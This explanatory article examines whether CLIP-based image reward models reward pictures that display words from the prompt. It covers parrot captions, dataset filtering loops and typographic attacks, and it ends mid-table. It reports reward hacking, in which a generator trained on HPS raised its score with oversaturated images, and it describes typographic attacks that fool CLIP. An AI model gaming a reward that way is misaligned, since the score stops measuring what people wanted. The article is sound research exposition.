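# Do CLIP-based image reward models favour pictures that display words from the prompt?

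## How do CLIP and the reward models built on it score an image?

An image reward model takes a text prompt and a picture and returns one number, which developers treat as a measure of how well the picture suits the prompt. They use these scores to compare text-to-image models (generators), to pick the best of a generator's pictures, and to train generators. Many reward models are built on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching pictures with captions.

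Given the prompt "a turtle", a CLIP-based scorer may rank a picture of a turtle on a beach below the same picture with the word "turtle" written across the sky, because CLIP learned from web captions that often repeat words printed in the picture. Most people would presumably prefer the plain picture, since the prompt didn't mention lettering. If the scorer does rank the lettered picture higher, a program that keeps the top-scoring candidate will keep that one, and training on the score will push an image generator towards adding words to its pictures.

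### Contrastive training

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because almost any sort of text can accompany a picture on the web. They then switched to the easier task of matching each picture in a batch to its caption.

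In each training step, the program draws $N$ pairs of pictures and captions; Radford and colleagues used 32,768. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder does the same for each caption. A linear projection gives both kinds of vector the same number of dimensions, and the program rescales each one to length 1. The resulting picture vectors are $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and the caption vectors are $v_1,\dots,v_N$. The dot product $s_{ij}=u_i\cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for picture $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A batch of 32,768 pairs yields about 1.07 billion such similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to real pairs.

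Next, the program divides every similarity by a number $\tau$, the temperature, and applies a softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand logarithm is the log-probability of the correct caption given picture $i$, and the right-hand one is the log-probability of the correct picture given caption $i$. Training adjusts both encoders and the temperature to reduce $L$, which moves the embeddings of real pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

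Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01, which caps the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine similarity with the image is only 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^{5}$, or about 148, times the probability.

Any feature of a picture that helps to distinguish its caption from the 32,767 others in the batch lowers CLIP's training loss. The loss has no term for objects, so a printed word can help as much as a pictured shell.

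Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, took the finished encoders as they were and used the cosine to grade machine-written captions. For a caption vector $c$ and an image vector $v$,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and generally saw values between zero and about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of positive scores. Many later papers omit this step and report the cosine itself as the "CLIP score".

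CLIPScore did well at its original job of grading captions. On one standard set of expert caption ratings, its rank correlation with the human grades was 0.512, against 0.449 for SPICE, an established measure that, unlike CLIPScore, needs human-written reference captions. But that test compares captions for a fixed photograph, whereas scoring a generator means comparing pictures for a fixed prompt, and these often differ in ways the prompt leaves open. The plain cosine is a weaker guide for this task. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranked first of six generators by average CLIP score but fourth when people ranked them.

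### Learning from human choices

The usual remedy is to show people pairs of pictures, record which one they choose, and train the encoder until its scores predict those choices, which makes it a preference reward model. One example is PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), which keeps CLIP's design unchanged. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application in which a user types a prompt, sees two generated pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user chooses again. The version of the dataset used for PickScore contains 583,747 training comparisons from 4,375 users.

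For a prompt $x$ and a picture $y$ the score is still a dot product of two encoder outputs, multiplied by CLIP's learned scale $T$ (the $1/\tau$ of the loss above):

$$s(x,y)=T\cdot E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

A softmax over the two pictures' scores gives the predicted probability that the user picks $y_1$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)}+e^{s(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2))}}$$

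This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s for contests between pairs. It gives each contestant a hidden strength and predicts the win rate from the difference between the two. A difference of 1 gives a predicted win rate of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. With $T$ at CLIP's ceiling of 100, a strength difference of 1 corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.01. So if the word in the sky raises the cosine by 0.01 and nothing else changes, the model will predict that 73% of users prefer the turtle picture with the word.

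Fine-tuning then adjusts the encoder weights to bring the predicted probabilities closer to the recorded choices, with a tie counted as half a win for each image. On the held-out test set, PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy, against 60.8% for the same CLIP model before fine-tuning and 68.0% for human annotators who had not written the prompts. Random guessing gets 56.8% because the scoring rule gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often picks prettier pictures than CLIP does, and that these sometimes follow the prompt less faithfully.

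Fine-tuning ran for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each and took less than an hour on eight GPUs. The total of 512,000 comparisons was less than one pass through the data, whereas the encoder had already been trained on billions of captioned pictures. Human choices can correct a tendency from that earlier training only where the compared pictures reveal it. If few pairs differ in whether they display words from the prompt, the encoder learns little about ignoring those words.

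### The encoder inside each model

It therefore matters which encoder a reward model started from and what data that encoder was trained on. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned "CLIP-H", and the sample code in GitCode's copy of the *PickScore v1* model card loads the matching input processor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. OpenAI's CLIP series stopped at a smaller size, ViT-L/14. The larger ViT-H/14 comes from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14* lists its training data as LAION-2B, the English part of a larger web collection. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that the full collection has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. All of the pairs had passed a filter based on CLIP similarity, so an earlier CLIP model helped determine which captions ViT-H/14 was trained on.

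*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) found that OpenAI's encoders and the open ones improve differently with scale despite identical architectures and similar recipes, and attributed the difference to the training data. An effect of printed words measured in one family may therefore be larger or smaller in the other.

HPSv2 (Human Preference Score v2) has the same ViT-H/14 backbone as PickScore (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024, *ReNO*). It was fine-tuned on about 798,000 human choices. Recent training papers mostly use version 2.1, which was released in 2024 and, according to the *HPS v2* GitHub page, was trained on higher-quality data.

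MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score), introduced in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also starts from CLIP-H but departs from the plain dot product. Every patch of the picture attends to the individual words of the prompt, and a mask removes words irrelevant to the quality being judged. For aesthetics, the mask keeps prompt words close to terms such as "light", "color" and "clarity"; for agreement with the prompt, it keeps words close to terms such as "quantity" and "position". The study's annotators rated each pair of images on aesthetics, detail, agreement with the prompt and overall quality. For agreement with the prompt, they were instructed to look for redundant as well as missing content, so an annotator who followed the instructions had grounds to mark down the word over the turtle.

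ImageReward is related to the CLIP-based reward models, but Xu and colleagues built it on BLIP. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes BLIP's training as a mix of CLIP's contrastive objective and two others: deciding whether a picture and a text match, and writing captions. *BLIP* (2022) also reports cleaning the web training data by removing noisy captions and adding synthetic ones. ImageReward combines picture and prompt features through cross-attention, and a small network turns the result into a score. Xu and colleagues also tried CLIP in place of BLIP. It predicted human choices with 62.98% accuracy, compared with 65.14% for BLIP.

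Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replace CLIP and BLIP with a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, because they argue that CLIP and BLIP extract too limited a set of features. They use Qwen2-VL, in the 7-billion-parameter version according to PyPI's *HPSv3* page. For each picture, the model outputs the mean and spread of a score distribution instead of a single score. The predicted probability that one picture wins against another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both pictures' distributions. The same page lists the accuracy of the unmodified CLIP ViT-H/14 on the HPSv3 test data as 48.6%, slightly worse than chance.

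| Scorer | Starting model | How it forms the number | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | Cosine × 2.5 | None |
| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Cosine × learned scale | 583,747 |
| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Scaled cosine | About 798,000 |
| MPS | CLIP-H | Masked cross-attention, then dot product | 918,315 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Cross-attention, then a small network | 136,892 |
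| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | VLM features, then a small network | 1.17 million |

### What developers do with the score

Ranking is the mildest use of these scores. A generator makes several pictures for one prompt, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Human raters preferred PickScore's selections to those of plain CLIP in 71.3% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues selected from up to 64 candidates. Ranking doesn't change the generator, so a flaw in the score can only favour lettered pictures that the generator already makes.

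Ranked pictures can also become training data. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated 16 candidates per prompt for an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture. They used the candidates that the reward model scored highest and lowest as "preferred" and "dispreferred" examples, without a human checking the pairs, and trained the inpainting model to favour the preferred ones.

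Reinforcement learning ties the image generator more closely to the score. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The training program lets the generator finish a picture, scores it, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Because the training uses only the score, any program that outputs a number for a picture can be the scorer.

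When the scorer is a neural network, a program can use it more directly, by calculating how each pixel should change to raise the score and passing that gradient back into the generator. Xu and colleagues did this with ImageReward, applying the gradient at a randomly chosen late step of the denoising. Eyring and colleagues kept the generator's weights frozen and used the gradient to adjust the starting noise, for up to 50 rounds per picture. Their score was a weighted sum of HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. An optimiser with access to gradients can find whatever raises the score, including things that no annotator saw.

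Finally, researchers report average scores as benchmarks. Kirstain and colleagues recommended PickScore for this after finding that its ranking of generators correlated at 0.917 with human raters' ranking, even on ordinary photo captions. But sharing a backbone between the benchmark and the training reward, as PickScore and HPSv2 do, is a problem because an error inherited from the shared encoder would raise both scores.

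These scorers are old for this field but are still used. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by reinforcement learning on one reward at a time. In 300 iterations, their method raised the CLIP score from 0.225 to 0.343 and, in a separate run, HPSv2.1 from 0.173 to 0.391. They also trained on PickScore. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, used HPS as a training reward. Their survey of recent methods lists HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards for DanceGRPO, and PickScore for Flow-GRPO.

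Liang and colleagues also used a reward based on optical character recognition (OCR), software that transcribes the text visible in an image. The OCR reward measures how closely the transcript matches the words that the prompt asked the generator to write, so it applies only to prompts that request lettering. A CLIP score uses the same cosine similarity for "a turtle" and "a sign that reads TURTLE".

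Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training score by exploiting the scorer's flaws, without improving what the score was supposed to measure. Hong and colleagues saw this when they trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS. The scores rose while the colours became oversaturated and the images matched the prompt less well. Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 favours bright, vivid, crowded pictures and that PickScore tends to favour the opposite. Since the two share a backbone, training on human data must be able to change what the encoder rewards, at least for qualities such as colour that differ in nearly every pair. Fewer pairs differ in unrequested lettering, though some generators do produce it.

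## How did CLIP learn to match words written in pictures?

CLIP was trained only on pictures and their captions, and some captions repeat words printed in the picture. On those pairs, an encoder that recognises the letters can get a lower loss than one that recognises only the object. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) coined the term "parrot caption" for a caption that repeats at least one word displayed in its image.

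### A batch of covers and posters

This example uses a batch of four picture-caption pairs, with captions from examples that Lin and colleagues print. Two pictures are book covers, captioned "Nobody Knows But You by Anica Mrose Rissi" and "Wine Sense: The Art of Appreciating Wine by Steve Shipley". The other two are posters, captioned "Bon Jovi Poster from Arco Arena on 15 Mar 93: 11 x 17" and "Poster: KEEP CALM AND LOVE WILL SINGE". The example assumes that the temperature has fallen to its floor of 0.01, so the program multiplies every cosine by 100 before the softmax. The cosines below are invented, but they lie in CLIP's usual range.

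| What the encoder recognises | Cosine with the right caption | Cosine with the other captions | Probability of the right caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Books and posters | 0.30 | 0.30 (same kind), 0.20 (other kind) | 50% | 0.69 |
| Letters | 0.30 | 0.27 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.30 (same kind), 0.20 (other kind) | 95% | 0.05 |

An encoder that distinguishes books from posters can narrow the choice to the two book captions, but it has little basis for choosing between them because neither describes the cover art. Matching the letters in the picture to those in the caption works much better, even for an encoder that can't distinguish a book from a poster.

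The pressure to learn to read is stronger in real batches. If 1,000 of the 32,768 pictures are book covers, an encoder that recognises only "book" can give the right caption a probability of 0.1% at best, for a loss of 6.9. To reach 96%, the right title's cosine similarity to the picture has to be about 0.1 higher than that of each of the other 999. Memorising which artwork belongs to which title would also work, but only for covers that appear more than once in training, whereas reading works on new covers too.

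Reading the words in a picture helps CLIP match it to its caption only if the caption contains those words too. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial parrot captions in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They took two collections of photographs, in which each photograph had five human-written captions, and gave every photograph its own number. They pasted the number across the top of the picture in handwritten digits and added the same digits to the end of its captions. Then they fine-tuned CLIP on the altered pictures and captions, and trained a smaller model, VSE++, on them from scratch.

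When the test pictures and captions also had numbers, both models matched them perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero. It had learned only the digits, even though every caption still described its photograph. CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. When Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers on only the pictures or only the captions, CLIP's performance didn't drop, and VSE++'s dropped slightly when the numbers were in the captions. Performance also fell further as more distinct numbers were used, as expected if the models were using them to tell pairs apart.

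This is an extreme case, because every pair carried a unique code that was enough to identify it. Web captions repeat printed words only some of the time, and CLIP clearly learned about objects. How much it also learned to read depended on how common parrot captions were in its data.

### Reading in the original CLIP

Early in CLIP's development, Radford and colleagues noticed that it was starting to recognise text in pictures, and this ability seemed to improve steadily during the project. They tested the ability on several sets of pictures without further training, by comparing each picture with a text for every possible answer. CLIP identified 90.0% of words cropped from photographs, but only 51.0% of house numbers in street views. It identified 88.4% of handwritten digits, less than the 92.5% achieved by a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels.

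Radford and colleagues also turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of black text on a white background, and tested whether CLIP could tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. CLIP scored 67.9% without training on this task and 80.5% after they fitted a linear classifier to its image vectors. A basic language model that was given the actual text, and pooled its word vectors without regard to order, scored 80%. The best of 56 other image models reached 59.0% with the same kind of classifier, so image models of the time did not generally pick up this ability.

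CLIP probably learned to match written words from captions that repeat the words shown in their pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI can count such captions in the original 400 million pairs, because OpenAI did not release the dataset. However, the list of 500,000 search queries used to collect the pairs supports this explanation. It included the names of much-searched Wikipedia articles, which presumably brought in plenty of film posters and album covers with their titles as captions.

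### Parrot captions in LAION-2B

The ViT-H/14 encoder inside PickScore and HPSv2 was trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset. Its captions are alt-texts, the descriptions that web authors attach to pictures for screen readers and browsers that can't display the image. If a picture consists mostly of words, a good alt-text repeats them. Shops also repeat the words in a picture when they name a product after the slogan printed on it, as in "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug".

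Lin and colleagues ran DeepSolo, a program that finds and transcribes text in photographs, on 1,985,284,122 LAION-2B images. For each pair they took the set of words in the caption and the set of words in the transcript, and divided the number of shared words by the number of caption words:

$$\text{repetition rate}=\frac{|\text{caption words}\cap\text{displayed words}|}{|\text{caption words}|}$$

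In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a clock with "Be Mine" on its face has the caption "Be Mine Wall Clock". Two of the caption's four words appear in the picture, so its rate is 50%. A caption with any rate above zero counts as a parrot caption.

DeepSolo found text in 1.08 billion images, or 54.6% of the dataset. In 664 million of these, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the picture. This is 61% of the images with text and a third of the whole dataset. Lin and colleagues' own counts don't support the statement in their introduction that over 90% of captions share a word with the image. Averaged over all pairs, the picture displayed 15.4% of the caption's words.

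These rates depend considerably on the matching rule. DeepSolo misreads some words and performs poorly on pictures that contain more than 100 words, about 2% of the dataset. To allow for misreadings, Lin and colleagues also counted words that differed by only a few letters, and the average rose to 30.5%. This looser rule also matches some different words with similar spellings, so the true average is probably between the exact and near-match figures. The count of parrot captions may also be too high, because a single shared "the" appears to be enough for a caption to qualify.

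Most parrot captions repeat only a few of the words in the picture, but many repeat nearly all of them. The bigger a word is in the picture, the more likely the caption is to contain it. Lin and colleagues sorted the images into 100 groups by visual similarity, and every group included some pictures with text, so dropping a few categories such as book covers would not remove the problem.

They ran the same count on two other datasets. CC12M is a collection of web pictures with alt-texts that Google researchers selected by rules, without CLIP. MMC4 consists of web pages with pictures among longer passages of text, and its builders used CLIP to match the pictures with passages.

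| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.99 billion | 9.2 million | 527 million |
| Images with displayed text | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Caption words also displayed, all images | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| The same, with near matches | 30.5% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Caption words also displayed, images with text | 28.2% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| The same, with near matches | 55.8% | 43.0% | 31.3% |

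(For CC12M and MMC4, Lin and colleagues appear to have swapped two of the rates. The order here is the one that agrees with the share of images containing text.)

MMC4's low rates are a poor measure of how often its texts repeat displayed words, because its passages are much longer than captions. A picture that displays five words of a 50-word passage gets a rate of only 10%. CC12M is the fairer comparison, since its texts are also alt-texts. Its pictures contain text less often, and when they do, the captions repeat fewer of the words.

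### One CLIP chooses the next one's data

Lin and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how LAION chose its pairs. *LAION-5B* reports that the builders collected about 50 billion pictures with alt-texts and computed the cosine for each pair, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32 for English captions and a multilingual CLIP for the rest. They discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of the total. A CLIP that can match printed words to captions gives higher scores to pairs with parrot captions, and painting the words out of the pictures does lower those scores. An English pair that would score 0.26 without the printed title may therefore pass because the title adds 0.03. The next CLIP then trains on data with a larger share of parrot captions, where matching printed words helps more.

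Other datasets use the same filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists a cut-off of 0.3 for the earlier LAION-400M, while DataComp, a later project for comparing ways of choosing training data, kept the top 30% of its pool. Dataset builders have a good reason to filter, because it can make the trained model more accurate. Lin and colleagues list a CLIP trained on DataComp's unfiltered "large" pool. Without ImageNet training, it correctly classified 45.9% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object. *DataComp* (2023) reports 55.3% for a LAION-style filter on a pool of that size.

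CC12M weakly supports the idea of a loop. CLIP was not used to select its pairs, and its captions repeat fewer displayed words, as expected if the loop exists. But CC12M's own selection rules may have removed parrot captions. *Conceptual 12M* (2021) explains that the dataset relaxes the procedure behind a smaller one, in which one step compared the caption with the labels that an image-recognition program gave the picture. Such a rule favours captions that name the depicted object. The cleanest test would be to count parrot captions in LAION's 50 billion pairs before and after the filter, which Lin and colleagues did not do.

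Better evidence comes from models trained on different selections from one pool. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". Adding words so that a model responds to them instead of the object is called a typographic attack. They computed each photograph's cosine with the object's name and with the written word, and took the higher one as the model's answer. The models they tested included several that the DataComp project had trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of its pools.

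| Selection from the pool | Object beats word: ViT-B/16, "large" pool | Object beats word: ViT-L/14, "xlarge" pool |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| LAION-style filter | 79.2% | 74.9% |
| CLIP-score filter | 71.2% | 57.6% |

With the notes covered, all six models chose the object at least 97% of the time, so the differences between them come from the writing. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that the CLIP-score filter passes on the weakness of the model that does the filtering. A comparison with the LAION-style filter fits this inference. The LAION-style filter scores pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which picked the object in 60.8% of the attacked photographs. For the CLIP-score filter on the large pool, DataComp used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which picked it in only 40.1%, and the model trained on the pairs it selected was also misled more often.

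However, the LAION-style filter, which is the closest to the one behind PickScore's encoder, made no difference on the larger pool. Besides changing the share of parrot captions, filtering leaves a smaller, cleaner set that is repeated more often in training, and a model may read better just because it is better trained. For example, some of Westerhoff and colleagues' weakest models, which were trained on small pools, chose the object about 90% of the time with or without the note, presumably because they could barely read.

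Models can also learn to read without any CLIP filter. Lin and colleagues rendered single words on blank backgrounds and computed the cosine between each picture and the same word as text. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, 0.338 for the model trained on DataComp's unfiltered large pool, and 0.368 for the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The loop could explain why the LAION-2B model scored higher than OpenAI's, but the unfiltered model did too. Small gaps between models mean little because each has its own typical range of cosines, but an unfiltered sample of the web was evidently enough to teach a model to match rendered words.

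Later CLIP models are not always easier to mislead. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 chose the object over the word on the sticky note in 39.7% of cases, while the same architecture trained on LAION-2B did so in 69.2%. The LAION model prefers a word to an object less often, even though it matches words on a blank background more readily. The ViT-H/14 behind PickScore and HPSv2 chose the object in 63.0% of the photographs, and in 99.2% when the note was covered. The filter therefore probably strengthened a tendency that models already learned from web captions, by an amount that varies with the filter and the data pool.

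### Training on parrot captions

To test directly what such captions teach, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on chosen parts of LAION-2B. They used two image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, and subsets of 3 million and 12 million pairs. Within each size the only intended difference was the choice of pairs. These are the shares of ImageNet photographs that the models trained on 12 million pairs classified correctly:

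| Training pairs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| No picture displays text | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Every picture displays text | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Every picture displays text, captions repeat none of it | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Captions with at least 30% of their words displayed | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Captions with all of their words displayed | 1.7% | 2.1% |

The fourth row is the most informative. Models trained on pictures full of text came within about a point of those trained on random pairs, as long as the captions didn't repeat the text. Once the captions repeated 30% or more of their words, the models lost most of their ability to recognise objects.

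The models may have ignored the objects because reading was easier, or because the captions said too little about the objects for anyone to learn from them. For example, a caption that is only a book's title doesn't mention a book. Lin and colleagues' runs can't distinguish between these explanations. In Bleeker and colleagues' experiment, the captions still described the scene and VSE++ ignored it anyway, so the ease of reading can be enough on its own. But in the most extreme LAION subsets, the lack of information in the captions must play a part too.

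In the first comparison, the models trained only on pictures with text scored highest on the rendered words, ahead of those trained on random pairs and those trained on pictures without text. However, raising the share of caption words displayed in the picture from 30% to 100% did not improve text spotting at either subset size. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the captions with the largest share of displayed words are shorter, and so offer fewer words to learn from.

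Lin and colleagues did strengthen it by choosing pairs differently. They painted out the displayed text, rescored each picture with OpenAI's CLIP, and selected pairs by how far the score fell. This may work better because it picks out text that a CLIP model can use. DeepSolo can transcribe small or ornate lettering that is lost when the training program shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so such pairs count as parrot captions but do little to teach the model to read.

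The same runs show a weakness of the CLIP score as a measure of data quality, because a new model learned less about objects from the subsets with higher average scores. With 3 million pairs and a ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy was 18.1% for pairs whose score rose when the text was removed from the picture, 4.1% for those whose score fell by at least 0.1, and 0.9% for those whose score fell by at least 0.3. With the text still in place, the average CLIP scores of these subsets were 0.319, 0.351 and 0.376. This doesn't contradict DataComp's gain from filtering, because a cut-off at 0.28 also removes many captions unrelated to their pictures.

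Lin and colleagues repeated the first comparison with 3 million pairs from CC12M, which was not filtered with CLIP and whose captions repeat displayed words less often. Training on pictures with text harmed object recognition much less. A ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 20.6% when no training pictures contained text and 16.1% when all of them did, compared with 22.8% and 7.1% for LAION-2B. The model still learned to read, as the average cosine for rendered words rose from 0.121 to 0.220.

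BLIP, the model ImageReward is built on, responds to parrot captions in a similar way. Lin and colleagues trained one version on 3 million LAION pairs with text in every picture and another on 3 million pairs with no text in the pictures. After further training on each task, the first version correctly answered 19.1% of questions about writing in photographs, compared with 13.7% for the second, but it was slightly worse at captioning ordinary photographs. Parrot captions are therefore useful to anyone who wants a model that can read signs and labels, which is one reason not to expect them to disappear from training data.

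### Newer training data

Text is just as common in the pictures of more recent datasets. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports that a filter for images containing text kept 50.3% of MC-2B, a set of two billion web images. In the same study, a model trained without captions on only the 1.3% of images that contained charts and documents scored 4.3 points higher on tests of reading text and charts than a CLIP model trained on the full set. So a network can learn to tell written words apart without captions. But a reward score depends on giving the letters on a cover the same vector as a typed title, and a network needs captions to learn that.

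MetaCLIP, Meta's open reconstruction of OpenAI's recipe, selects captions by matching them against a list of queries instead of scoring pairs with CLIP. Its models were still no harder to mislead than LAION's in Westerhoff and colleagues' tests. The two ViT-B/16 versions chose the object over the sticky note in 58.7% and 60.8% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the LAION-2B model. This suggests that the filtering loop is not the main cause.

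Machine-written captions might reduce the problem if they describe the scene instead of copying the lettering, although a captioning program that reads text well can also produce parrot captions. In Westerhoff and colleagues' list, a MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 trained with machine-rewritten alt-texts chose the object in 66.6% of photographs, compared with 62.3% for one trained on MetaCLIP's full web data. This is a small gain from a single comparison. The rewriting also starts from the original alt-text, so many of the printed titles and names probably remain.

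Google's SigLIP models did better. The ViT-B/16 version, trained on Google's WebLI data, chose the object in 81.4% of cases, and larger versions reached 84% to 89%. SigLIP replaces the softmax over the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of picture and text. This loss still rewards reading, since the letters on a cover help to decide whether a title belongs to it. The training data may matter more than the loss, but these results can't separate their effects.

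*SigLIP 2* (2025) adds a decoder that writes the caption from the image features, and the decoder's loss has the same weight in training as the matching loss. For the cover of *Nobody Knows But You*, the decoder must produce the title word by word. Where the training captions still repeat displayed words, this should train the image encoder more strongly to preserve the lettering.

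## What happens inside CLIP when it reads a word?

CLIP's image encoder passes a picture through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, units that each output a number depending on what the picture contains. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the pictures that most increase the output of individual neurons near the end of the stack. They worked mainly on a mid-sized version of OpenAI's CLIP.

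One neuron in CLIP responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues called these neurons multimodal, after cells in the human brain that respond to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. They also show a neuron in an older image classifier that responds to photographed faces but barely to drawings or text.

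If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its name, writing the name on something else can mislead the model. In the best-known demonstration, which The Decoder reported, OpenAI's researchers put a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Goh and colleagues measured how often such typographic attacks succeed by writing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the top class changed to the intended one.

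| Written word | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues' best attack had a 97% success rate. These rates overstate the effect of an average word, because the researchers chose words that worked. They found some by inspecting neurons that responded to text and others by trying short class names.

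The test used a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, without the text encoder. Photographs of bins may well show the word "trash", but few photographs of Siamese cats can show the word "meow", so the image encoder must have learned from captions to connect that word with cats.

### Separating spelling from content

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested this connection on a larger scale with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They gave the image encoder a photograph and a set of pictures that each showed one category name on a white background, then picked the name whose vector was closest to the photograph's. This was correct for 15.6% of photographs in a set with 365 kinds of scene and for 10.6% in ImageNet. Guessing would get less than 0.3% on either set. When the names were given to the text encoder as typed text instead, CLIP got 37.3%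 and 56.7%. CLIP can therefore match a picture of the word "playground" to a photograph of a playground, but much less reliably than it matches the typed word.

They also tested meaningless strings. They made pictures showing 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters, then had CLIP match each picture to its typed version among the 20,000 of the same kind. CLIP matched 76.4% of the words and 61.8% of the random strings correctly. When it matched typed text to pictures instead, it was correct for 91.5% of the words and 79.2% of the random strings.

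Because CLIP can match nonsense strings, Materzyńska and colleagues asked whether spelling occupies its own part of CLIP's vectors. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix $W$ that turns each vector of 512 numbers into a shorter one. Each training example had five parts: an ImageNet photograph, its typed label, a picture of an unrelated string, the same string typed, and the photograph with the string written on it. Half the strings were nonsense.

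Some pairs of these items share the string, such as the lettered photograph and the typed string. Others share the object, such as the lettered photograph and the label. If $L_{\text{string}}$ and $L_{\text{object}}$ are CLIP's matching losses summed over the two kinds of pair, the loss for a matrix that keeps spelling is

$$L_{\text{spell}}=L_{\text{string}}-L_{\text{object}}+\gamma\,\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

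They made a second matrix, which discards spelling, by swapping the signs of the first two terms. The final versions of both matrices use only some of the pairs.

The last term is zero when the rows of $W$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix can keep some directions of CLIP's space and drop others, but it can't stretch any of them. With all 512 dimensions, it would only rotate the space and leave every cosine unchanged. So if such a matrix isolates spelling, CLIP already stored spelling in separate directions. Without this constraint, the second matrix's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

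The matrix that keeps spelling worked best with 64 dimensions, and the one that discards spelling worked best with 256. The table gives the share of correct matches on strings that Materzyńska and colleagues held out from training. The text in the photographs in the last two rows consists of real words.

| Match | Original CLIP | Spelling kept | Spelling discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its label | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
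| Lettered photograph to the object's label | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Picture of a real word to the typed word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
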